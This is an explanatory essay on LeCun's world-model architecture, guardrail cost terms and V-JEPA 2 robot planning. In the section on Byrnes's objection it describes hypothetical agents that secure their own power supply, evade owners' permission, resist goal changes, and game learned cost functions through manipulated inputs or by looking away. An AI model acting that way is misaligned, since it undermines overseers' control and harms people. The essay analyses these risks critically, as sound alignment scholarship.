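# World-model research after JEPA: the safety promise and the published work

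## World models, planning and guardrail objectives: the background

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an agent's actions. For example, given the current state of a kitchen and a proposed movement of a robot's arm, it estimates the state of the kitchen a moment later. An agent with such a model can predict the results of possible actions before taking any, then carry out the ones whose predicted results score best.

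Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, set out a design for machines of this kind in 2022 and has argued for it ever since as the successor to the language models behind today's chatbots. He expects such machines to be more capable, and also safer because a designer can build limits into the procedure the machine uses to choose its actions. Several startups now build world models, including AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta.

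### What the model predicts

In *World Models*, a survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a world model to an early design by Schmidhuber, in which a controller worked alongside a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They name three properties that separate a world model from other predictors. First, it is action-conditioned, meaning that its predictions depend on a proposed action, so one can ask what would happen if a car turned left instead of right. Second, one can run it for many steps, feeding each prediction back in as the start of the next. Third, something downstream uses the predictions, such as a planner or, last on the survey's list, a safety check.

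People also use the term "world model" more loosely. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority CNIL, describes video-game simulators, 3D scene generators and driving simulators that are all called world models. It does not count pure video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, because users cannot change an action partway through a clip and see a different outcome.

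The obvious approach is to predict the next camera image pixel by pixel, but much of an image is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Meta's video model, gives the examples of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree. A model that must predict every leaf uses capacity on this unpredictable detail, and if it averages over all the places a leaf might be, it produces a blur. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder (itself a neural network) turns the image into a long list of numbers, and the model predicts the numbers for the missing or future part of the scene instead of its pixels. The space of these learned numerical summaries is called the latent space. The encoder and predictor learn together, so the encoder can favour what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and drop the rest.

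This freedom allows the encoder to give the same numbers for every image, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. Assran and colleagues guard against it by taking the prediction's target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, through which no training signal flows.

An encoder's "summary" is not necessarily smaller than its input. A well-known model that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018 compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. But V-JEPA 2's encoder turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, which makes 360,448 numbers, compared with 196,608 colour values in the frame. The result is a summary because it keeps some information and leaves out the rest. This matters for safety because later stages of the system cannot take into account anything the encoder drops.

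### Planning as search

Suppose a household robot has to bring a mug of tea from the kitchen to an armchair, and it receives the goal as a picture of the mug on the table beside the chair. With an action-conditioned world model, the robot can search for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, so it doesn't need a rehearsed routine.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into points in latent space.
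2. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts where each would lead.
3. A formula gives each predicted outcome a number, the planning cost. Lower is better, and the planner adjusts the sequences to bring it down.
4. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
5. It takes a new picture and starts again from step 1.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. In the version of Assran and colleagues the cost fits on one line. Write z for the current latent state (with the position of the robot's hand), g for the latent state of the goal picture, and P(z, a) for the state that the model predicts after the whole action sequence a. The planner looks for the a that minimises

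cost(a) = | P(z, a) − g |

where the bars stand for the absolute differences, number by number, added up. To find it, the planner draws action sequences at random from bell curves, scores them, keeps the best few, refits the curves to those and repeats, a technique called the cross-entropy method.

Other planners use gradient descent to minimize the cost function. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models, and each level's coarse plan supplies subgoals for the level below. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up that tries to reduce the computation this requires, the standard search starts with between 25 and 800 guesses at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

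A model that predicts each step from its own previous prediction accumulates errors, which Zidan and colleagues count among the persistent problems of the field. Step 5 is important because it discards the accumulated error by starting the next plan from a new picture. It cannot undo an action, so if the first move knocks over a mug, the next plan has to start from the spill.

LeCun calls systems that choose their actions like this objective-driven AI. LeCun (2023), in the slides for a talk at MIT, distinguishes two kinds of term in the cost. The **task objective** measures the distance from the goal, as the formula above does. The **guardrail objective** is a fixed part of the cost, or a hard limit, meant to rule out harmful outcomes whatever the task. (Its forerunner in the 2022 design was an untrainable module that computes the agent's "discomfort".) In the simplest arrangement,

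total cost = task objective + w × guardrail objective

with w a weight that the designer picks. The choice between a weighted term and a hard limit is a real one. Under a finite weight, a large enough gain on the task can pay for a small enough violation. A hard limit throws out every plan that breaks it, and sometimes no plan will be left and the robot will have to stand still. Either way, the guardrail has to look at the whole predicted path, whereas the one-line cost above looks only at where the path ends.

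### Two senses of "controllable"

LeCun's talks usually present control and safety together. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) promises systems that are "steerable and safe". In a Paris talk of February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he wants them "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts this with the fine-tuning that language models rely on. Crest Africa, a news site, quotes him on machines that can act only "towards completing objectives we give them, subject to guardrails". Acting only on the objectives it is given and obeying guardrails are separate properties, and a machine can have either without the other.

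In the example of the robot carrying tea, suppose a toddler is on the floor between the kitchen and the armchair. *Goal-following* means that the robot delivers the mug where the owner asks, whether that is beside the armchair or on the desk. *Constraint-keeping* means that it does not carry hot tea over the child's head, wherever the mug is going. The world model may well predict the child's position correctly. But if the cost contains only the task objective, the routes over and around the child score the same because they end in the same place. If the planner looks only a few seconds ahead, the route over the child scores better because it is shorter. A robot that takes this route is following its goal and has not malfunctioned. Conversely, a robot that never leaves its charger keeps every constraint but does not deliver the tea.

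Success at goal-following ordinarily counts as capability, because even a buyer with no interest in safety would return a robot that takes the tea to the wrong room. Researchers score it that way too. Assran and colleagues, for example, report how often their robot arm grasps or places an object, averaged over ten trials, and compare the rates with those of rival systems. Goal-following does seem to be part of safety in a broad sense, since a machine pursuing some goal other than the one it was given would be dangerous. But it doesn't protect a toddler in the robot's path, and customers will pay for it anyway.

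A success rate doesn't measure whether a robot keeps to its constraints, so that needs separate evidence. A robot that delivers nine out of ten mugs has the same success rate whether it carried them over a child every time or never.

Sample size is a further problem. Ten trials will show that a robot can usually do something, but even if none of them contains a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 for p).

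Better planning does not necessarily bring better behaviour. Zidan and colleagues describe how a system that optimises inside an inaccurate model exploits the model's errors. By the same logic, a planner that searches harder may find more plans that the guardrail term wrongly scores as harmless. Good evidence would therefore come from trials where the planner could violate a constraint and violations are counted separately, preferably with a comparison in which the guardrail is switched off.

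LeCun does have an argument that connects prediction to safety. In Seoul in October 2026, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system acts in ways that are "proper or safe" if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This is a fair point, because a robot that cannot foresee a spill will avoid it only by luck. Guardrails therefore need prediction, but the same predictor would work just as well in a robot without guardrails, so progress in prediction is not by itself progress in keeping a system within its constraints.

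### The dispute over language models

LeCun is hopeful about world models, but he said in 2025 that reaching human-level AI just by scaling up language models "is just not going to happen", again according to Language Log's transcription.

One of Yann LeCun's arguments concerns data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report on an interview with him, gives his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each. That is less than 100 terabytes, and it is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models have through text.

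Bytes are a crude measure, since two successive glances at the same room are nearly identical. The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone. Chatellier points out that models that also take in images, audio and video came to market in 2024 and capture some physics, though inconsistently.

Another argument, which LeCun made in Seoul, is that guessing the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics, but most of the real world is much less predictable than language.

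Two older arguments against language models have not held up well. The first, recorded in *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on the 2023 MIT talk, is that if each token goes wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the answer, so it doesn't cover models that correct their own mistakes. World models also build each prediction on the last, so their errors can compound in the same way from one camera picture to the next. The second argument, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, is that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response, however hard the question. But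 models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer use more computation on harder questions.

By October 2026, LeCun acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026). A proof is a long answer that a single error can invalidate, so this concession fits poorly with the 2023 formula. He added that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he took much the same position at a Paris conference in July, saying that language models are useful and handle symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence.

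Language models made large gains in mathematics and coding in 2025 and 2026, but most of their progress was in areas where LeCun now concedes that they do well. His critics can say that he keeps having to concede more of these areas, and he can answer that nobody has a robot that does housework. The dispute is open, but the safety promise matters however it ends. If world models replace language models, a great deal will depend on whether their guardrails work. If they are used only in robots and vehicles, the guardrails will still matter to the people near those machines.

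### The question and the literature

According to Digital Watch's summary, LeCun expects future systems to be "safe by construction". If that is the plan, one would hope to find research that defines a guardrail objective, puts it into a planner and tests whether it holds. How much of the published work on world models does this, and how much concerns prediction, planning and robot control instead? What best explains the balance?

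LeCun made the safety promise in his 2022 proposal and in talks since. Meta's V-JEPA 2 and the 2026 planning papers, including H-JEPA, continue the line of research he started and implement parts of his design. AMI Labs has publicly described what it intends to build. World Labs, Runway, Odyssey and General Intuition pursue world models outside LeCun's companies and laboratories, so their work shows whether any imbalance between the safety promise and the published work is limited to his camp. A separate body of research does add safety constraints to learned world models, which gives some idea of how hard this is.

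## LeCun's 2022 proposal and the promise of built-in guardrails

LeCun's promise of safe machines rests on a design he put online in June 2022 on OpenReview, a site where researchers post papers for open comment. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. LeCun calls it a position paper and writes that almost all of its ideas come from other people, so his contribution is mainly to fit them together. It would be unfair to judge the paper as an engineering specification, but he refers listeners back to it in his talks of 2023 and 2024, so it is the natural place to learn what a guardrail would consist of.

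### The six modules

Suppose again that a household robot has to bring a mug of tea to the armchair. The configurator sets up the other five modules for the request. Perception uses camera images to estimate the current state of the room. The actor proposes sequences of movements, and the world model predicts where each would lead. The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". A short-term memory stores the real and predicted states with their costs. The actor then uses the planning loop described earlier to search for the plan with the least predicted discomfort.

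LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a slight change in a proposed movement would change the cost. The actor can then improve a plan by repeatedly making small changes that lower the cost. Where this doesn't work well, as in a choice between turning left and turning right, he allows other search methods.

Planning like this is slow, and the agent has a single world model, so it can plan only one task at a time. LeCun therefore gives it two ways to act. In Mode 2, it plans as above. In Mode 1, a policy network goes straight from the current state to an action. The policy learns by imitating plans from Mode 2, and when it acts it uses neither the world model nor the cost. A guardrail in the cost can therefore affect the action only through what the policy learned in training. A robot that has often brought tea through an empty flat could do the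 same when there is a toddler on the floor. A designer could add a check before each Mode 1 action, but the paper doesn't include one.

Perception raises a related difficulty. LeCun wants the configurator to direct perception towards what the task requires, since only a small part of the scene matters for any given task. But a guardrail needs information that the task may not require, such as where the child is. LeCun describes a technique that could help, in which the designer attaches extra outputs to the predictor and trains them to predict quantities the designer considers important. This pushes the encoder to keep that information. He suggests the technique for making the model more useful at its tasks, but an output trained to locate every person in the room would work the same way.

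### The cost module

The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures how bad a state is right now. The critic is a trainable network that estimates how much intrinsic cost is still to come. Each half is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + u₂ IC₂(s) + … 

TC(s) = v₁ TC₁(s) + v₂ TC₂(s) + … 

Here s is a state, IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v. To score a plan, the planner adds up C over all the predicted states, so the score covers the whole path and not only its end.

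Most of LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms for a robot concern the robot itself. It would feel discomfort when something applies too much force to it, when it enters a place with dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, or when it uses too much power or runs low on battery. Other terms would make it learn, such as a drive to stand up and walk or to explore unfamiliar situations. A few terms concern people, so the robot might find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, and might feel discomfort when it wields a dangerous tool.

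LeCun gives these examples in prose, without a formula for any of them. Some formulas would be easy to write, since a battery gauge already produces a number. No gauge measures human pain, so something else, almost certainly a trained network, would have to recognise it in the predicted state of the room.

LeCun says in one sentence that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent a "behavioral collapse" or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. He doesn't spell out the mechanism. Presumably, a system that can adjust its own cost function can lower that cost without improving anything in the world.

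Even when the terms are fixed, the configurator changes each weight u to suit the task, and nothing in the formulas stops it from setting the weight of an inconvenient term to zero. LeCun warns of a similar danger, that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". This is the paper's only use of the word "guardrails". He therefore suggests that the configurator should change only the weights in the intrinsic cost, and that more flexible adjustments should be made in the critic. This restriction would still allow a weight of zero, so a designer who followed it would also need to set a minimum for the safety terms.

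The critic learns from the agent's memory, which stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. In training, the critic takes an old state, s at time τ, together with the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded a while later, at time τ + δ. It then adjusts its parameters to make its prediction error smaller:

error = ( IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ) )²

Suppose the planner predicts three seconds ahead, and a tilting mug would scald a child after five. The intrinsic cost of every predicted state is low because nobody is hurt yet. Only the critic can give this plan a bad score, and only if it has learned from similar states that ended badly. LeCun allows the memory to store states imagined during planning as well as real ones, but for the critic to learn from an imagined scald, the world model must have predicted it and the intrinsic cost module must have given it a high cost. The immutable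 intrinsic cost therefore covers harm within the planning horizon, while protection against later harm depends on the critic's learned estimate.

The world is also partly unpredictable, so LeCun wants a world model that can predict several possible futures for the same plan. The planner could then minimise the average cost over these futures, or a combination of the average and the variance. This choice matters for a guardrail because a plan with a 1% chance of a guardrail cost of 100 has the same average cost as a plan that is certain to incur a cost of 1, which might represent brushing against a curtain.

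LeCun has a good argument for specifying behaviour through cost functions. Hand-programmed reactions fail in situations that the designer didn't foresee. For example, a rule that stops a robot when something is half a metre in front of it doesn't help if a child comes from the side. A cost on predicted contact with a person covers every direction, provided that the model predicts the contact, and the agent finds a way to avoid it through planning.

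### Where the paper's pages went

The paper has 62 pages, 48 of them main text. By the printed page numbers, the sections on the cost module and the training of its critic run from page 13 to page 16, and the section on designing and training the world model runs from page 16 to page 37. The world model gets between five and seven times as much space, depending on how partial pages are counted. This excludes an overview that gives both modules a few paragraphs each.

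Much of the discussion of the cost module covers the critic and the general case for objectives. Two paragraphs on page 14 and one in the overview describe what the intrinsic cost might contain.

Page counts are a crude measure of attention. LeCun spends his pages on world models because, he writes, designing and training them is arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades. His list of what is missing from the proposal is a better guide to his attention. It includes whether a hierarchical JEPA can learn from video at all, how the actor should search, how the memory should represent beliefs, and how the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part, should choose subgoals. The list omits the question of what to put in the intrinsic cost, although he expects further problems to surface.

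### From drives to guardrails

A year later, LeCun gave safety a much larger place in his account of the cost. In his slides for the MIT talk of July 2023, he defines guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and sets them beside the task objective. The older hard-wired drives still appear, on a separate slide. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs apply to the entire path. In the version with several levels of planning, guardrails apply at every level, so they cover both a coarse plan, such as taking a taxi to the airport, and the detailed movements.

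The slides list three guardrails, all for a chatbot: factuality, toxicity and style. The chatbot would plan its answer in latent space by minimising the task and guardrail costs, and a language model would then turn the plan into words. According to the slides, minimising the costs "gives guarantees", and the system would not need reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is commonly used to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

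The slides give no formula for any of the three guardrails and report no test of one. Each would be hard to write as a fixed term. A factuality cost has to distinguish true answers from false ones, which is a large part of what is difficult for language models, and a fixed one would go out of date. Minimising a cost guarantees at most that the cost is low. Whether the answer is true depends on how well the cost measures truth and how faithfully the language model puts the plan into words.

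In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun repeats the definition word for word and adds that systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He used much the same phrase in Paris in February 2025, and AMI Labs has adopted the wording. The Harvard slides on the architecture again show guardrails as labelled boxes in a diagram, without formulas.

Fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, and an unusual prompt may bring the old behaviour back, whereas a term in the planning cost applies every time the system plans, whatever the user asked for. However, a toxicity cost would probably be a network trained on labelled examples, and it could fail on unusual inputs just as a fine-tuned model does. The design moves the learned judgement from the part that produces the answer to the part that scores it, which makes the judgement easier to find and test but not necessarily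 more reliable.

LeCun is more cautious elsewhere in the 2023 slides. He concludes that guardrail objectives "can make them safe", and his list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and learning the cost modules.

### What a guardrail does to a choice between plans

In LeCun's slides, the planner minimises the task and guardrail objectives together, which suggests a weighted sum. He has also spoken of machines that pursue their objectives "subject to guardrails", and in mathematics "subject to" introduces a hard limit. Researchers outside his group have tested constraints in learned world models, but simple arithmetic is enough to show what each arrangement depends on. In the weighted sum, the total is again the task objective plus w times the guardrail objective.

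Plan A is to carry the tea over the toddler. Task cost here includes the time taken, so this quick route has a task cost of only 1, but its guardrail cost is 3. Plan B is to carry the tea around the toddler, which has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted correctly | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |
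| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, harm underestimated | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |

At a weight of 0.5, the robot chooses plan A, because 2.5 is less than 4. At a weight of 2, it chooses plan B, because 4 is less than 7. The choice flips at a weight of 1, where both plans cost 4. So the designer has to decide, for situations that nobody has seen yet, how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of danger.

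Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the child will crawl out of the way, so plan A's predicted guardrail cost is only 0.5. At a weight of 2, plan A's total cost is 2 and plan B's is 4, so the robot carries the tea over the child. The robot would choose plan B only if the designer raised the weight above 6, and with such a weight it would make long detours around trivial risks. If the predicted guardrail cost were 0, raising the weight would have no effect on the choice.

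A hard limit avoids the problem of choosing a weight. With a limit of 1, the planner would reject plan A at its true guardrail cost of 3, however quick the plan was. But at the mistaken value of 0.5, plan A would pass the limit too.

In this example, the guardrail is correct and the prediction is wrong. The robot would make the same choice if the world model correctly predicted the mug above the child but the guardrail term gave that scene 0.5 instead of the correct 3.

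### Byrnes's objection

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes works full time on what such a cost term should contain. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work. But he objects that nobody knows what code in the intrinsic cost module would give strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to be controllable or to care about people.

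Byrnes argues that some of the terms LeCun suggests would make an agent harder to control. An agent that dislikes a low battery, and is clever enough to realise that its owners may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. It could charm the owners or arrange things so that it doesn't need their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Alignment researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that an agent will usually do better, whatever it wants, if it keeps running, has resources and prevents others from changing its goals. According to Byrnes, removing these three terms wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to work at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell leads to the same incentives. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either, since sociopaths also feel hunger and pain but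 do not reliably return kindness.

This argument applies only to a planner that can model its owners' intentions and search over long stretches of time. A robot that plans a few seconds ahead can't represent a scheme for keeping itself charged. But LeCun ultimately wants to build machines with human-level intelligence that plan over long periods, so he still has to address the argument.

LeCun describes the terms meant to make the agent kind in only a few phrases, so Byrnes then supplies a procedure for building them. Workers look at video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby people are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The designers then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

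Byrnes's example of what could go wrong is a machine that straps people into beds and puts them on heroin drips. The people are delirious, keep thanking the machine and feel no pain, so the scene might get the highest score on every question. He isn't predicting this particular outcome. The problem is that the network learned from ordinary scenes, and a powerful agent can bring about scenes that are nothing like them. The critic has the same problem, since it must estimate the future cost of situations unlike any in its memory.

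Planning makes both problems worse, because a search for low costs also finds costs that are low only by mistake. Suppose one harmful plan in a thousand is wrongly scored as harmless, and these errors are independent. A planner that examines ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding such an error. If it examines 5,000, the chance is over 99% (1 − 0.999^5000). Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a good score from watching films of happy people. The agent starts editing its own films and discovers strange textures that raise the score far above what any real scene would.

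One remedy would be to penalise plans that lead into unfamiliar territory. LeCun's 2023 slides similarly list, among the problems to solve, how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain. Byrnes thinks the idea has promise but worries that it would cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research. That seems acceptable for a household robot but would be a much more serious drawback for a machine meant to make scientific discoveries.

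The same slides give LeCun's answer to the alignment problem, though not as a reply to Byrnes. He recommends trial and error, with tests in sandboxed (isolated) systems, and adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities" because they make laws. The comparison partly supports him, since laws work tolerably well without a complete theory of human values. But legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, and judges interpret them in unforeseen cases. The 2022 paper rules out changing the intrinsic cost through learning or outside modification, so it could be amended only in the next version of the machine.

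Byrnes worries that trial and error takes time, and that if other parts of the research advance faster, people could know how to build a capable, self-interested agent before they know how to build a friendly one. He therefore thinks the problem of building a friendly agent should come before the rest of the programme. He compares LeCun's proposal to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species in which only a few sentences address whether the species will care about humans.

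He anticipates the reply that the paper is an early sketch, but he concedes too much when he grants that it treats every other part of the AI just as briefly. LeCun spends more than twenty pages on the world model, even naming a training method and describing the terms of its loss function, but only a few paragraphs on the content of the intrinsic cost.

In the comments, Byrnes separates two claims of very different strength. The first is that LeCun's proposal for the intrinsic cost would "almost definitely" lead to AIs that want to kill us. This claim assumes capability far beyond any household robot's, and it depends on how Byrnes filled in missing details, in ways LeCun might reject. The second is that nobody has a better proposal that would justify real confidence. This claim matters most for the safety promise, and nothing in the 2022 paper or the 2023 slides refutes it.

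### A fixed cost and a changing model

A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes as input a latent state from perception or the world model, rather than the raw video Byrnes had imagined. Byrnes replied that this might make the scoring network generalise somewhat better but would also make the labelling harder. People can say whether someone in a video looks happy, but a latent state also reflects how the machine interprets the scene, which people can't read off a list of numbers.

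Byrnes also noted as a problem that the latent variables change as the system learns, while the intrinsic cost is immutable. He wrote, "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work".

Suppose that in March the 17th number in the latent state tracks the distance between the mug and the nearest person, and the guardrail penalizes values below 0.5. By June, after further training, the 17th number tracks the brightness of a lamp, and the distance is encoded across a dozen other numbers. The guardrail still penalizes low values of the 17th number, so it now responds to the lamp and no longer protects anyone from the mug.

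The designers could stop training the encoder once the guardrail is in place, but the robot couldn't learn to represent new things, including new dangers. They could retrain the guardrail every time the encoder changes, but it would no longer be immutable. They could also base the guardrail on camera images, which keep their meaning when the encoder changes. That would work for the present moment but not for planning, because a JEPA predicts latent states, not images. LeCun acknowledges that the architecture loses the ability to generate outputs. A separate network could translate predicted states back into images, but its errors would carry over into the guardrail's evaluation.

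### Could a modified design work?

One commenter suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text that people can understand. People could then inspect this text, and presumably a fixed rule could refer to it. The translators would still need updating as the model changed. The commenter didn't know how to train them alongside the critic but thought engineers could solve this.

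Another suggestion was to treat immutability as a matter of degree. An "immutable" module would learn very slowly, because engineers would revise it carefully between versions. The higher levels of the world model would also learn slowly, so that the cost terms, the translation networks and people's understanding of the machine could keep up. The commenter thought these levels might have to stay almost unchanged over any five-year period. In the example above, the 17th number would then keep its meaning long enough to be useful. But the system would lose much of what makes a learned world model attractive, and a company would find it hard to wait five years while its competitors retrained their models every few months.

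Two longer posts grew out of the discussion under Byrnes's article. One is titled *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (May 2023). (H-JEPA here means LeCun's 2022 idea of a hierarchical JEPA, not the 2026 model of that name.) The other proposes to align such an agent by training it on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. This is an odd solution for an architecture that LeCun offers as the successor to language models, but language models have absorbed a great deal about what people consider acceptable. Another commenter noted that GPT-4 seemed capable of some moral reasoning. Byrnes replied that he knew of no way to get from human text or films to a plausible copy of the human intrinsic cost.

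One commenter proposed improving the objective by having the agent predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and free from manipulation. This would deal with the heroin example, since few people would approve of that outcome beforehand. Byrnes agreed that it was easy to make LeCun's proposal less bad. His own ideas make it at least possible that an AI would not want to kill people, but he considers this far short of having strong reason to believe that it would not.

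Another commenter described a weakness that would remain even if nobody could alter the cost module: an agent can change what reaches the module. A robot that incurs a penalty whenever it sees a child in danger could avoid the penalty by pointing its camera elsewhere. LeCun's world model would help, because it is also meant to fill in what the sensors miss. If the guardrail scores the model's best estimate of the room and not just the current camera image, the robot can't avoid the penalty by looking away, at least as long as that estimate still includes the child.

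Byrnes does see an advantage in having separate modules. The world model and the critic may each be uninterpretable, but engineers know which is which, what each does and how it learns, and this allows interventions that would not otherwise be possible. He also suspects that the human brain's counterpart to the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that an AI would need only some of them. People could write and check that many lines, but he thinks nobody yet knows what they are.

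## V-JEPA 2: Meta's video model and its robot tests

In June 2025, researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, published a paper testing parts of LeCun's 2022 proposal on real robot arms. LeCun is a co-author, and the paper cites the proposal in its opening sentence. Its first model, V-JEPA 2, learns from internet video to fill in missing parts of a scene. The second, V-JEPA 2-AC, builds on the first by learning from robot recordings to predict how an arm's movements change the scene. A planner uses these predictions to choose what the arm does.

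### Learning from video

V-JEPA 2 learns from more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, and about a million still images. The training program cuts each clip into blocks that are 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. It hides large regions of the picture for the whole length of the clip, so the model can't just copy the missing part from a neighbouring frame. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and a much smaller network, the predictor, has to work out the numbers for the hidden blocks. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

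loss = | P(Δ, E(x)) − sg( E′(y) ) |

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the positions the predictor has to fill in. The bars again mean the sum of absolute differences, taken only over the hidden blocks.

The target comes from E′, a second copy of the encoder. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the target as a fixed set of numbers and adjusts only the other side of the formula to match it. After each step, every weight in E′ moves a tiny part of the way towards the matching weight in E:

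new E′ = 0.99925 × old E′ + 0.00075 × E

At this rate, E′ would need about 900 steps to close half the gap to an encoder that stood still.

The stop-gradient and the slow copy help prevent collapse because the encoder can influence its own target only gradually and indirectly. Collapse is still possible, since the loss would be zero if both encoders gave constant outputs, but it doesn't happen in practice.

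Much of the paper is about scale. Assran and colleagues start with a 300-million-parameter encoder trained on 2 million videos and measure its average accuracy on six recognition tests. Increasing the dataset to 22 million videos adds 1.0 percentage point, enlarging the encoder to 1 billion parameters adds 1.5, and training for longer adds 0.8. Using longer clips at higher resolution brings the total gain to 4.0 points and the average to 88.2%.

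The best version correctly classifies 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements. On kitchen videos, its five best guesses for the action one second ahead include the right one 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. A classifier that sees only the encoder's output, without the predictor's forecast, does almost as well on the kitchen test, and Assran and colleagues conclude that this test mostly requires understanding the current scene. Accuracy drops sharply when the model has to predict further ahead, up to ten seconds, partly because people's next actions are not fully predictable.

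### Learning what a movement does

A model that fills in missing video can't compare actions, because nothing in its input represents an action. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on top of it. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people operate a table-top Franka robot arm by remote control. (The H-JEPA researchers used the same dataset in 2026.)

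Each clip lasts four seconds and has 16 frames. For each frame, the dataset records three numbers for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action is the change in these seven numbers from one frame to the next.

The training loss has two parts. In one, the predictor receives the real frames and actions so far and predicts the latent state of the next frame, 15 times per clip. In the other, it predicts two steps ahead, using its first prediction to make the second. This gives it some training in predicting from its own imperfect output, which it must do whenever planning requires predictions more than one step ahead.

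The researchers used no rewards or labels for success or failure. This makes the data easy to collect, and clips of failed attempts are as useful as clips of successful ones. But it also means that the training doesn't mark a cup on the floor as worse than a cup on the table. The model can learn to predict both outcomes, and any preference between them has to come from the planning objective.

Freezing the encoder also keeps the meaning of the latent states fixed. An immutable guardrail of the kind Byrnes questioned would need this, but the model can no longer learn to represent anything new once the encoder is frozen.

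Assran and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. For the same arm movements, the decoded pictures showed the cup moving when the gripper was closed and staying in place when it was open. In a longer prediction, the cup ended up slightly lower than in reality, and the backgrounds were blurry. The researchers used these pictures only to inspect the model. A guardrail could also use them, but it would have to work with the same position error and blur.

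### How the planner chooses a movement

The planner receives its goal as a photograph and minimises the distance, defined earlier, between the predicted latent state and the photograph's latent state. It looks ahead a set number of actions, called the planning horizon, and compares only the state predicted after the last action with the goal.

The planner's cross-entropy search draws 800 candidates in each round and keeps the best 10. After 10 rounds, it uses the mean of the final bell curves. In the robot tests, the planner looked only one movement ahead (a horizon of 1). The researchers found this sufficient because their tasks are "relatively greedy", meaning a robot can complete them by getting closer to the goal at every step.

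A planning horizon of one step would severely limit any guardrail. If a designer added a penalty for carrying tea over a toddler on the way to an armchair, it would affect the planner's choice only when the next movement would put the mug above the child. The planner would then probably stop or edge sideways, because the first step of a detour leaves the mug further from the armchair than a direct step does. To carry the tea around the child, a planner must be able to choose a worse position now to reach a better one later.

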